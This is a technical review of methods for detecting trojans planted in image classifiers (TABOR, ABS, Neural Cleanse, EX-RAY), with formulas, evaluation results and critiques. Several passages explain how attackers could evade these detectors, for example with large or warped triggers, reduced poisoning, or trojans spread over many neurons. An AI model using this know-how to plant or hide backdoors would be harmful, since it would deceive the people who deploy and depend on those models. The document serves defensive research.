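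**Overlaying triggers.** The fourth term comes from explanation methods, which look for the smallest part of an input that still produces the model's prediction. In an image with a trigger, that part should be the trigger. Guo and colleagues write the explanation as a second mask, $m_1$, and require the triggered image to reach the target class when the model sees only what $m_1$ keeps. They then set $m_1 = m$. If the mask contains only zeros and ones, everything outside the trigger vanishes and the term becomes

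$$R_4 = \lambda_6\, \ell\big(y_t, f(m\Delta)\big) .$$

The trigger must now make the model predict the target class without any photograph behind it. This excludes triggers that depend on the rest of the image. It doesn't directly penalise extra pixels, because a trigger with a superfluous border can also pass the test, so $R_1$ is needed to remove them. It also doesn't necessarily exclude natural features, because the network might still classify an antler on an empty background as a deer.

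The six weights start at small values. After each round of optimisation, the program adds the current trigger to clean images and measures how often the model mislabels them. If the rate reaches a chosen threshold, the program multiplies every weight by the same factor. Otherwise, it divides every weight by that factor. It stops once all four terms stabilise. Neural Cleanse adjusts its single weight in much the same way. Because TABOR scales all six weights together, the ratios between them stay as the researcher set them. For traffic signs, $\lambda_6$ started at $10^{-2}$ and $\lambda_1$ at $10^{-6}$. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs of many kinds of objects, $\lambda_1$ started at $10^{-3}$.

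Guo and colleagues picked these starting values by hand. They then tried two values for each weight, a factor of 100 apart, in all 64 combinations on one traffic sign model, and report almost no effect on detection. This test used only one trojan, an 8 by 8 square in the bottom right corner, so it provides little evidence about how well the weights would suit an unfamiliar trigger.

### Scoring the restored triggers

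The penalties reduce the number of false triggers, but the search still returns one for every class. The preprint therefore also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score for the quality of the trigger. For an image of $d$ by $d$ pixels, the score is

$$A = \log\frac{\lVert F\rVert_1}{d^2} + \log\frac{s(F)}{d(d-1)} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{att}} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{crop}} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{exp}} .$$

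$F$ is 1 where the restored trigger is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the first two parts measure area and scatter. The other three are success rates: $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{att}}$ for the trigger on clean images, $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{crop}}$ for recognising the true class after the trigger region is removed, and $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{exp}}$ for the model's prediction from the important features alone. A real trigger should have a low score. TABOR calculates the score for every class and applies the same median-based test as Neural Cleanse.

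The examples below are invented. They assume 32 by 32 pixel images, natural logarithms and success rates of 1 except where the table gives another value.

| Candidate trigger | Area | $s(F)$ | $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{crop}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 square in a corner | 16 | 8 | 1 | −9.0 |
| 16 isolated pixels | 16 | 64 | 1 | −6.9 |
| 8 by 8 square over the sign | 64 | 32 | 0.3 | −5.0 |

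If their masks were solid, the square in the corner and the isolated pixels would both have an L1 norm of 16, so Neural Cleanse would rate them equally suspicious. TABOR's score separates them. Geometry affects the score more than effectiveness. A trigger that works on only half the images loses 0.7, no more than a trigger with twice the area and the same scatter.

### What changed in 2020

For the conference version, Guo and colleagues dropped three of the four penalties and kept only $R_1$. They also moved the explanation method out of the search. TABOR now restores a trigger for each class, adds it to clean images, and looks for a refined mask $\hat m$ that keeps as little of those images as possible while the model still predicts the candidate class:

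$$\min_{\hat m}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(\hat m\,x')\big) + \lambda E(\hat m) .$$

The final trigger is $\hat m\Delta$. This pruning step penalises superfluous pixels directly, which $R_4$ did not. A new score then compares the mask before and after pruning:

$$A = \log\frac{\lVert m\rVert_1 - \lVert \hat m\rVert_1}{d^2} - \log \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{att}} .$$

Guo and colleagues expect a real trigger to lose little in pruning and to work on more images than a false one, so its score should again be low. The trigger's size still affects the verdict, although they say that the score makes no assumption about size, shape or position. A mask cannot lose more than it contains, so a small mask gets a low score however much of it the pruning removes. For example, a trigger that shrinks from 16 to 8 looks more suspicious than one that shrinks from 100 to 80, even though it loses a larger share of its size.

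| | 2019 preprint | 2020 conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties during the search | Size, scatter, blocking, overlaying | Size |
| Role of the explanation method | One of the penalties | Separate pruning after the search |
| Score for the outlier test | Area, scatter and three success rates | Mask lost in pruning and attack success |
| Triggers it considers | Geometric shapes or common symbols in a corner | Regular shapes, neither very large nor over the key object |
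| Main comparison | 40 trojaned and 2 clean models, two image collections | 100 trojaned and 5 clean models, five image collections |

The abstract of the 2020 version gives a total of 112 networks. The additional ones include deeper networks, networks with two trojans, and two models from the Trojan Attack.

### Results by trigger size, shape and position

The preprint's main experiment used BadNets-style poisoning to make 20 traffic sign models and 20 ImageNet models, which sorted photographs into 50 classes. The triggers were squares in the top left or bottom right corner and Firefox logos in the top right or bottom left. They measured 6 to 14 pixels across on traffic signs and 20 to 100 on ImageNet. The largest covered about a fifth of the image in both cases.

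Guo and colleagues judged the restored triggers by their overlap with the real ones. Precision ($p$) is the share of the restored mask that lies inside the real trigger, and recall ($r$) is the share of the real trigger that the restored mask covers. The F1 score combines the two as $2pr/(p+r)$. Each row below covers five models, one for each trigger size, and the F1 scores are averages calculated from the preprint's results.

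| Images | Trigger and corner | Correct target, Neural Cleanse | Correct target, TABOR | F1, Neural Cleanse | F1, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | White square, top left | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Traffic signs | White square, bottom right | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Traffic signs | Logo, top right | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Traffic signs | Logo, bottom left | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
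| ImageNet | Black square, top left | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | Black square, bottom right | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet | Logo, top right | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Logo, bottom left | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

(The preprint prints an F1 score of 0.616 for one Neural Cleanse result in the ImageNet top left row. The precision and recall beside it give 0.06, which the average here uses. Where a restored trigger missed the real one completely, its F1 score counts as 0.)

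Trigger size does not explain Neural Cleanse's failures. On traffic signs, it found the correct target once at each of the five sizes, and both of its successes on ImageNet were with 60 by 60 pixel triggers. These results cannot separate the effect of shape from that of position, because the squares and logos never appeared in the same corner.

The results for white squares also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who could detect white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels on traffic signs. In the preprint, Neural Cleanse missed nine of ten squares within that limit. According to the 2020 version, the networks had the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the training or the settings of Neural Cleanse. The baseline in the TABOR experiments therefore looks unusually weak. For large triggers, however, *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box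 DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) provides some independent support for the criticism, as it also reports that Neural Cleanse cannot reconstruct them and so has low accuracy.

Results on deeper networks also suggest that the baseline, Neural Cleanse, was unstable. Guo and colleagues trojaned a deeper traffic sign network with an 8 by 8 square and a deeper ImageNet network with a 40 by 40 logo. Neural Cleanse identified both trojans without flagging false classes, though it had missed the same triggers in the shallower networks. These results suggest that detection depends a good deal on the particular network, although Guo and colleagues conclude that a model's complexity does not affect it.

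TABOR's restored triggers match the originals better on average, although many are only fragments. For the 100 by 100 logo in the top right corner, 93% of the restored mask lay inside the real trigger, but the mask covered only 11% of the trigger. For the 20 by 20 logo in the bottom left, 5% of the mask lay inside the trigger and covered 1% of it. TABOR identified the right class, so the result counts as a detection, but the restored trigger is incorrect by the preprint's definition.

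### Results on five image collections

The 2020 version adds handwritten digits and two face collections, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and YouTube Face. Guo and colleagues also applied TABOR's new score to the triggers that Neural Cleanse restored, which separates the benefit of the score from the benefit of the search. Each row covers 20 trojaned models, and fidelity is the average F1 score.

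| Images | Correct target, Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with TABOR's score | TABOR | Fidelity, Neural Cleanse | Fidelity, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 19 | 20 | 0.584 | 0.680 |
| Traffic signs | 5 | 11 | 20 | 0.447 | 0.638 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 | 0.110 | 0.424 |
| LFW | 16 | 19 | 20 | 0.186 | 0.259 |
| YouTube Face | 15 | 18 | 20 | 0.172 | 0.272 |
| All | 54 | 82 | 100 | | |

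TABOR identified 46 more trojans than Neural Cleanse. The new score alone accounts for 28 of these, and the new way of restoring triggers accounts for the other 18. Neural Cleanse also flagged three models for the wrong class, so it would have warned the user about 57 of the 100 models.

TABOR's 2020 fidelity figures for traffic signs and ImageNet probably describe its 2019 method. They match the averages of the 2019 results to within rounding, as do the Neural Cleanse figures, and the ImageNet match holds only if the average includes the value of 0.616 that looks like a misprint. Reusing the Neural Cleanse results would make sense if the models were the same, but TABOR's method of restoring triggers had changed since 2019. It's unclear whether the detection counts also describe the older method.

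TABOR raised no false alarms on clean models, but it was tested on only five, so the evidence is as thin as in the original tests of Neural Cleanse. In 11 of the 100 trojaned models, including 5 of the 20 traffic sign models, it flagged at least one clean class along with the target. If it made such errors equally often on clean models, a user would reject about one in nine of them. The two versions of the paper disagree about Neural Cleanse. The preprint's results show a false alarm on the clean traffic sign model but not on the clean ImageNet model, while the text of the 2020 version reports one on each.

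Like Wang and colleagues, Guo and colleagues regard extra flagged classes as harmless. When they repaired models by unlearning, the average success rate of the attackers' triggers fell to between 1.5% and 11.2% with TABOR. With Neural Cleanse, the average success rate was still 75.5% on traffic signs and 89.6% on ImageNet. They attribute the difference partly to how faithfully the triggers were restored, but missed detections account for nearly all of it in these two collections. If the models without a correct detection kept their original success rate of 99.9%, they alone would bring the averages to 74.9% and 89.9%.

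Fidelity does seem to matter in another comparison. With TABOR's score and Neural Cleanse's triggers, 39.2% remained on ImageNet. On the same assumption, the 15 correctly identified models averaged about 19% after repair, compared with 5.8% for TABOR.

When a traffic sign model and an ImageNet model each had two trojans with different target classes, TABOR identified both targets and flagged no other classes. When both trojans had the same target, TABOR and Neural Cleanse flagged the class but restored only one trigger. In the preprint, Guo and colleagues repaired these models and scanned them again. TABOR then found the remaining trigger in the traffic sign model but not in the ImageNet model, and Neural Cleanse found it in neither.

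TABOR takes two to three times as long as Neural Cleanse to restore triggers, according to the 2020 version. At that ratio, the full YouTube Face scan that took Wang and colleagues 5.2 hours would take 10 to 16 hours on the same hardware.

### How far the method depends on the trigger

In the preprint, Guo and colleagues consider only triggers that are geometric shapes or common symbols in the corner of an image. They argue that a trigger in the middle could hide the object and make a person suspicious, and that real attackers prefer simple shapes because these work reliably. All 40 trojans in the main experiment used triggers of this kind. The results therefore show that the penalties help with such triggers, but not whether they help with others.

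Physical attacks often break the assumption about position. Gu and colleagues put their Post-it on the stop sign itself, and an attacker who places a sticker in a street cannot keep it in the corner of a passing car's camera image. A small sticker might leave the sign readable and so incur little penalty from $R_3$, but one that covered the number on a speed limit sign would incur a large penalty, and the optimiser would tend to move away from the real trigger.

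*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* criticises TABOR for assuming that a trigger covers a very small, connected area. The paper's experiments include triggers that change every pixel slightly. TABOR's penalties on size and scatter would discourage its search from reconstructing such a trigger, though the search might still find a smaller pattern that activates the same trojan.

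That seems to have happened with the Trojan Attack. For the 2020 version, Guo and colleagues scanned the two face models that Wang and colleagues had used. TABOR identified both target classes and flagged no others, even though one trigger, the watermark, is not a regular shape. The restored triggers resembled the originals poorly. Neural Cleanse did equally well at detection, so TABOR's additions made no difference there.

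Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade TABOR with a very large trigger or one that blocks the key object. They suggest that people or a separate program could notice such triggers in the inputs, and that a defender could combine Neural Cleanse's search with TABOR's score. This combination identified 82 of the 100 trojans, but those trojans used regular triggers, so the result does not show how well it handles triggers that violate the assumptions. They also left experiments measuring each penalty's contribution for future work.

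Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, doubt that the assumptions hold when the attacker is an outside firm that controls the whole training process. They argue that such an attacker could evade Neural Cleanse and TABOR by changing how the model learns the trojan. They tested this claim on Neural Cleanse, which failed when the attacker lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) on the poisoned data. The claim about TABOR is an inference from its similar design.

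Jia and colleagues also list newer attacks that could defeat these detectors. WaNet slightly warps the whole image, and the Wasserstein backdoor uses a second network to generate the trigger. Neither leaves a compact shape in a corner for TABOR to restore. The experiments in both versions of the TABOR paper used attacks that predate the method and were not adapted to it. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) identify this as a common weakness in the field. In *TrojanZoo*, a benchmark of 8 attacks and 14 defences, they found that attacks designed with a particular defence in mind can evade most individual defences.

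## ABS and the search for compromised neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) looks for single neurons that can push the network's output towards one class, and reconstructs triggers only for the most suspicious of them. Neural Cleanse and TABOR instead reconstruct a trigger for every class and then test whether any of them looks planted. Liu and colleagues modelled ABS on electrical brain stimulation, in which researchers apply a current to selected neurons and observe the response.

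### Why a single neuron can reveal a trojan

In a poisoned training set, the trigger is the only visible difference between an original image and its relabelled copy, so the network learns it as a strong feature of the target class. Liu and colleagues argue that one neuron or a small set of neurons, which they call compromised, will come to represent this feature.

They also argue that a defender can find a compromised neuron from almost any clean image. Suppose we plot the output for one class against the activations of two neurons. In a clean network, the plot typically shows a hill, because only certain combinations of activations lead to that class. In a trojaned network, the plot for the target class shows a ridge that runs from one side to the other, because the trigger has to work whatever else the image contains. A defender who starts at any point and increases the compromised neuron's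 activation will cross the ridge, so ABS needs only one clean image per class.

Liu and colleagues assume that each target class has one trigger, that this trigger works on images of every class, and that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target class's output. They acknowledge that more advanced attacks may violate these assumptions.

### How a scan proceeds

ABS scans a network in six steps:

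1. It runs the network on one clean image per class and records the activation of every neuron.
2. It varies the activation of one neuron, holds the rest of that neuron's layer at the recorded values, and records the output for each class. It repeats this for every neuron and image.
3. For each neuron and class, it calculates how far the neuron can raise the class's output on each image from another class, and keeps the smallest of these rises.
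4. It ranks the neurons by the gap between the class they raise most and the class they raise second most.
5. For each of the top ten neurons, an optimiser looks for a trigger that excites the neuron but leaves its neighbours unchanged.
6. It adds the trigger to clean images and measures how many of them the network now assigns to a single class. Liu and colleagues call this share REASR, the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger.

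The output in step 2 is the score the network computes for a class before converting the scores into probabilities. In the paper's example, a network distinguishes airplanes from cars, and one of its neurons has an activation of 20 on a clean image. Raising the activation to 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, and the network labels the image a car. If the optimiser finds a pattern that produces the same activation on other images and makes the network label them as cars too, the network probably contains a trojan.

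### Measuring the effect of one neuron

Liu and colleagues call the output for a class, as a function of one neuron's activation, the neuron stimulation function. Its shape follows from the way the networks are built. Their neurons use ReLU, a rule that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. If $x$ is the activation that ABS varies, a neuron in the next layer has the activation

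$$f(x) = \max(0,\; w x + c),$$

where $w$ is the weight of the connection and $c$ collects everything that stays fixed. The graph is a straight line with one bend, or turn point, at $x = -c/w$. Later layers add such functions together and cut off the negative parts, so the final output also consists of straight segments, but with more bends.

Two bends are enough to produce a peak. The following function is invented to match the numbers in the example:

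$$Z_{\text{car}}(x) = 0.1 + 0.11\max(0, x-60) - 0.22\max(0, x-70).$$

It stays at 0.1 up to an activation of 60, rises to 1.2 at 70, and is back at 0.1 at 80.

A program can calculate all the turn points exactly, but their number can grow quickly with depth. With $N$ neurons per layer, each layer can add up to $N$ turn points to every existing segment, so there may be on the order of $N^k$ after $k$ layers. Real networks have far fewer, but Liu and colleagues still needed hours to scan a complex network this way.

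ABS therefore samples the function by starting from the recorded activation, trying higher and lower values, and running the rest of the network for each. Every output is a straight line beyond the last turn point, so ABS stops increasing the activation once all the slopes remain constant over several samples, including some at exponentially growing distances. It stops decreasing the activation at zero, the lowest value that ReLU allows. Wherever three neighbouring samples do not lie roughly on a line, ABS takes more samples between them.

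Sampling can miss a narrow peak. In the invented function, samples at 20, 50 and 80 all give 0.1, which looks like a flat line. To reduce this risk, ABS samples the outputs for different classes at slightly different activations. If the samples for "airplane" show a bend between 50 and 80, ABS samples that range more closely for "car" too. This works because a peak in one output often coincides with a drop in others, but ABS can still miss a peak.

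### Ranking the neurons

Write $Z_c(x)$ for the ordinary output for class $c$ on image $x$, and $Z_c(x, v)$ for the output when ABS sets the neuron's activation to $v$. The neuron's effect on the class is

$$r_c = \min_{x \notin c}\Big(\max_v Z_c(x, v) - Z_c(x)\Big).$$

The maximum finds the peak for one image, and the minimum takes the lowest of these peaks across the images. A neuron that responds to an ordinary feature may have a large effect on some images and hardly any on others, so its minimum is low. A compromised neuron should have a large effect on every image.

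ABS then ranks each neuron by the difference between its highest and second-highest values of $r_c$. Suppose one neuron raises "deer" by 9 and "horse" by 8, while another raises "airplane" by 6 and no other class by more than 1. ABS ranks the "airplane" neuron higher because its gap is at least 5, compared with 1. The neuron that raises both animals probably represents something they share, such as legs. Liu and colleagues found a neuron in a CIFAR-10 network that similarly raised two classes by close to the same amount.

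### From a neuron to a trigger

A high peak in a neuron's stimulation function shows what the network would do if the neuron reached a certain activation, but there may be no input that produces that activation. In one trojaned network for handwritten digits, a clean neuron and a compromised neuron had similar stimulation functions. When Liu and colleagues ran the network on all its inputs, including the poisoned ones, the clean neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, which was too low to affect the output, while the trigger raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

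They attribute this difference to what they call confounding. In a well-trained network, many neurons respond to the same part of an image, so a change that excites one neuron also affects others, which can cancel that neuron's effect on the output. The compromised neuron can change more independently because the trigger has to work on any image.

The optimiser therefore looks for a trigger that minimises

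$$w_1 D - w_2 A + w_3 \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

$A$ is the activation of the candidate neuron, $D$ is the change in the activations of the other neurons in its layer, and $m$ is the mask, which has the same role as in Neural Cleanse. A large penalty applies if the mask exceeds a size limit, which was 6% of the image in nearly all the experiments.

The formula does not reward triggers for reaching the target class. A trigger can excite the neuron without changing the label, so the success rate provides further evidence. Neural Cleanse compares the sizes of its triggers, whereas ABS limits the size and compares success rates. The code that the team later wrote for TrojAI, a US government competition in trojan detection, is closer to Neural Cleanse because, according to Liu, it also rewards triggers that raise the target class's output.

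ABS uses 30% of the clean images to find the trigger and the rest to test it. It also calculates REASR for 100 randomly chosen neurons and classifies the network as trojaned if a candidate neuron's score is an outlier compared with theirs. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the published code instead uses a fixed threshold of 88%.

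### Image filters as triggers

A trigger can also be an image filter. Liu and colleagues trained networks to respond to two Instagram filters: Nashville, which makes a photograph yellowish and increases its contrast, and Gotham, which makes it black and white with high contrast and a blue tint. No single mask and pattern can describe a filter, because it changes each photograph differently. They call this a feature space attack because only the network's inner neurons respond consistently.

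Steps 1 to 4 of the scan stay the same because they don't depend on what the trigger looks like. In step 5, the optimiser searches for a transformation of the whole image. The program combines the image with three processed copies, which contain the highest, lowest and average values around each pixel. It then multiplies the result by a set of numbers that the optimiser adjusts. The copies help because many filters depend on local brightness and contrast.

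Such a transformation could make any photograph unrecognisable, so the loss function rewards similarity to the original image, measured by a standard index called SSIM, instead of a small mask. With weights on this reward from 0.1 to 10, the average REASR on one group of trojaned networks was 98%. It fell to 25% at a weight of 100 and 10% at 1,000, presumably because the optimiser could no longer change the image enough. ABS covers only transformations that a single layer of this kind can express, and Liu and colleagues left more complex ones to future work.

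### The evaluation of 2019

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models, far more than earlier studies had used. They trained 170 of the trojaned models themselves with nine triggers: squares and irregular shapes in yellow and red, a trigger in several pieces, two faint patterns spread over the image, and the two filters. Most triggers covered about 6% of the image. The other seven trojaned models came from the papers on BadNets, the Trojan Attack and Neural Cleanse. ABS received one clean image per class.

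| Images | Network | Clean models | Highest REASR, clean | Trojaned models | REASR, trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 20 | 80% | 23 | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 20 | 80% | 23 | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 20 | 60% | 23 | 90–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 20 | 60% | 23 | 90–100% |
| German traffic signs | Network in Network | 20 | 33% | 23 | 97–100% |
| German traffic signs | VGG | 20 | 65% | 23 | 95–100% |
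| German traffic signs | ResNet110 | 20 | 53% | 23 | 93–100% |
| German traffic signs | LeNet | 0 | – | 1 | 100% |
| ImageNet | VGG | 1 | 20% | 9 | 90–100% |
| Faces | VGG | 1 | 10% | 2 | 100% |
| Ages | Small convolutional network | 1 | 38% | 1 | 100% |
| US traffic signs | Fast R-CNN | 1 | 5% | 3 | 77–98% |

In every task with a clean model for comparison, the trojaned models scored higher than the clean ones. The lowest trojaned score, 77%, came from a network that locates signs in a larger scene and has a picture of a bomb as its trigger. The corresponding clean model scored only 5%, but the highest-scoring clean CIFAR-10 models scored 80%, so no single threshold separates all the trojaned models from all the clean ones. The published code's threshold of 88% would miss the network with the bomb trigger.

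The difference between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10 may amount to one image, since ABS had only ten images for the ten classes and all the reported CIFAR-10 scores are multiples of 10%. In the notes to the code, Liu recommends using more images for more stable results and supplies a set of 50. The evidence on false alarms comes almost entirely from small images, since 140 of the 144 clean models were trained on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs.

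Measurements inside the networks support the idea of compromised neurons. In the Network in Network models for CIFAR-10, triggers that ABS built for compromised neurons increased the neuron's activation by an average of 102 times its original value, and the highest class output rose from about 10 to 113. Triggers for other candidate neurons increased activation by no more than 7.6 times, and the output rose from about 9 to 18. ABS found between two and eight compromised neurons per model on average, and any one of them was enough to reconstruct a working trigger.

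Liu and colleagues also tried ABS without any clean images. They used an optimiser to generate one artificial image per class, much as in the Trojan Attack, and used these images to scan the 23 trojaned Network in Network models for CIFAR-10. All but three still had a REASR of at least 80%. They do not claim that this works in general.

### Natural features that act as triggers

Deer antlers also explain why some clean models scored 80%. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and the reconstructed triggers looked like them and worked on most other images. Liu and colleagues regard this result as partly correct, because the pattern changes how the model labels other images, as a planted trigger would.

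Other networks have similar weaknesses. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found one in a publicly available ImageNet network. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made the network label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known kinds of trojan have natural counterparts in networks trained on clean data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, notes that such weaknesses also arise from shortcuts in the training data, such as grass that always appears behind cows. Natural features caused many false alarms for ABS in the TrojAI competition.

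A larger size limit makes these false alarms more likely because natural features have more room to appear in the trigger. But the limit also determines which trojans ABS can find. Liu and colleagues describe ABS as independent of trigger size, yet their own test on CIFAR-10 shows that this holds only if the limit is large enough:

| Size limit | REASR, trigger of 2% | 6% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
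| 2% | 100% | 8% | 23% | 25% |
| 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A defender who does not know the trigger's size would have to choose a generous limit. The 2019 paper does not report how clean models score with such a limit, but Liu, Shen and colleagues later tested several kinds of large trigger. In composite attacks, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car and an airplane in one picture. In reflection attacks, it is a faint reflection, like one in a window. Hidden-trigger attacks need a large patch because the attacker never shows the model the trigger itself during training.

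| Trojan | Size limit in pixels | Trojaned models ABS flagged | Clean models ABS flagged | Clean models flagged with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, ImageNet | Not stated | 7 of 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Composite, CIFAR-10 | 600 | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 4,000 | 6 of 6 | 16 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

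The 20 clean CIFAR-10 models came from the original ABS study, which set the limit at 6% of the image, or 61 pixels. With a limit of 256 pixels, a quarter of the image, ABS wrongly flagged 17 of them. ABS also did worse on ImageNet patches than the 2019 test on a single clean ImageNet model suggested.

The last column shows the effect of EX-RAY, an additional check on the triggers that ABS finds. Suppose a trigger makes the network label hummingbirds as juncos. EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of neurons in a late layer that distinguishes the two birds, so that swapping these neurons' activations between a hummingbird and a junco also swaps their labels. EX-RAY then finds the set that distinguishes hummingbirds with the trigger from hummingbirds without it. If the two sets overlap substantially, the trigger consists of features that normally separate the two classes, so EX-RAY treats it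 as natural. The check removed only one correct detection in the table, that of a hidden trigger. It can fail when a planted trigger resembles a natural difference between the classes. For example, it dismissed a red shape planted in a network for artificial traffic signs, because the source and target classes differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white.

### Thirty public models

Liu and colleagues also scanned 30 networks from the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection of trained models, without knowing whether any of them contained a trojan. Half of the networks estimated a person's age group and half classified gender. The team tested each reconstructed trigger on 1,000 images.

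One age network had a REASR of 88%, while the other 14 had values between 11% and 57%. Its trigger made the network assign most faces to the group aged 25 to 32. The network's accuracy was 71.2%, compared with an average of 75.3% for the others. Liu and colleagues call the network suspicious, "or at least faulty", but they could not confirm that someone had planted a trojan. As with the antlers, a strong natural feature could also explain the result.

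The highest score among the gender networks was 86%, for a trigger that made the network classify faces as female. This score is less remarkable because the other gender networks scored between 55% and 83%. With only two classes, many test images may already belong to the trigger's target class. If half the faces in the test set were women, even a trigger with no effect would score around 50%.

### The comparison with Neural Cleanse

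Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse five times on each of the same trojaned models because its result depends on the random starting point. For one CIFAR-10 network with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target, Neural Cleanse found something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and a shape that probably represents a wing in the other 40%.

The table shows the results for pixel triggers, most of which covered about 6% of the image. The times are for one image per class.

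| Images | Network | ABS | Neural Cleanse, one image per class | Neural Cleanse, all training images | Minutes, ABS | Minutes, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 98% | 22% | 67% | 2 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 98% | 27% | 60% | 5 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 6 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | 100% | 7% | 73% | 21 | 23 |
| German traffic signs | Network in Network | 100% | 22% | 78% | 4 | 263 |
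| German traffic signs | VGG | 99% | 22% | 60% | 9 | 503 |
| German traffic signs | ResNet110 | 98% | 33% | 67% | 26 | 840 |

Liu and colleagues call all these percentages detection accuracy, but the figures for Neural Cleanse and ABS measure different things. For Neural Cleanse, they count how often the flagged classes included the attacker's target. For ABS, they average the trojaned models' REASR, the share of images that the reconstructed triggers move into a class. A value of 98% therefore does not mean that ABS detected 98% of the models. Some clean CIFAR-10 models would score 80% on the same scale.

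The averages also don't always match the detailed scores. The comparison lists ABS at 100% for the network that locates US traffic signs, but the three trojaned models of that network scored 97%, 77% and 98%. ABS would probably still do better on a common measure, because nearly all the trojaned models scored above 88%. But the comparison doesn't show by how much, and it gives no false alarm rate for ABS.

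Neural Cleanse's detection rate depends heavily on the number of images. On CIFAR-10, it detected an average of about 20% of the trojans with ten images and about 67% with all 50,000. With few images, the optimiser can find a small pattern that happens to work on all of them, even for a clean class. Changing the settings to detect more trojans also caused more false alarms. In one case, the detection rate for VGG rose from 27% to 60%, while the share of clean models that Neural Cleanse accepted fell from 100% to 72%. For the filters, it detected no more than a third of the trojans, even with all the training images.

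Trigger size also affected detection. On a VGG network for CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected all triggers that covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those that covered 6%, and none that were larger. The table shows 60% for the same type of network and about the same trigger size, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They describe their results as consistent with the original paper, but Wang and colleagues had detected much larger triggers on traffic signs and handwritten digits. The main comparison therefore used triggers just above the size at which Neural Cleanse began to fail in this setting, and at the limit that ABS allowed.

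The running times differ because Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, while ABS runs only ten searches, whatever the number of classes. ABS also has to stimulate individual neurons, which takes longer the more neurons the network has, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. On the face network, which distinguishes 2,622 people and has millions of neurons, ABS took about five hours, nearly all of it for stimulation, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

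### Whether one neuron is enough

Every trojaned model in the 2019 evaluation had at least one neuron that was enough to reveal the trojan. Liu and colleagues also trained trojans to evade ABS and report that it still detected them, though it had to examine more candidate neurons. ABS has performed less well in independent tests.

Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a trojan that responded only if an image contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. The trigger worked on 99.9% of images, but ABS did not detect it. They attribute the failure to ABS's assumption of a single compromised neuron, since such a trojan can require several neurons to be active together. The test confirmed a limit stated by Liu and colleagues, who had explicitly excluded combinations of triggers. Veldanda and Garg could not run ABS on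 their other trojans because the program available to them supported only CIFAR-10 and one type of network.

Qiu and colleagues used the kind of trojan that ABS is supposed to detect, so their results are harder to reconcile with the original ones. Their triggers were a white square on CIFAR-10 and a white triangle on German traffic signs, each covering 3.5% of the image. They trained VGG16 and ResNet18 networks with different shares of poisoned data and scanned them with the published ABS code. The triggers worked on more than 99% of images in every case. ABS detected the trojans when half the training data was poisoned but missed them at 11% and 1.5%, where the REASR was almost the same as for clean models.

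Qiu and colleagues suggest that a large amount of poisoned data changes a few neurons drastically, while a smaller amount spreads the trojan over many neurons, none of which can activate it alone. When they deliberately spread the effect across the network, ABS missed the trojan even with half the data poisoned. They conclude that the assumption of one or a few compromised neurons rarely holds in practice.

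Liu and colleagues had also used small amounts of poisoned data, training most of their models in groups of three with 1%, 9% and 50% of the data poisoned. However, they report only one score for each group, and Qiu and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this score represents the whole group or its best case. If it is an average, a score of 100% would mean that ABS worked perfectly at 1%, which contradicts the later results. The two studies used different networks and triggers, and possibly different versions of the code, and Qiu and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of network, image collection and share of poisoned data. Even so, attackers usually poison a few percent of the data or less, so a method that needs much more would miss most realistic attacks.

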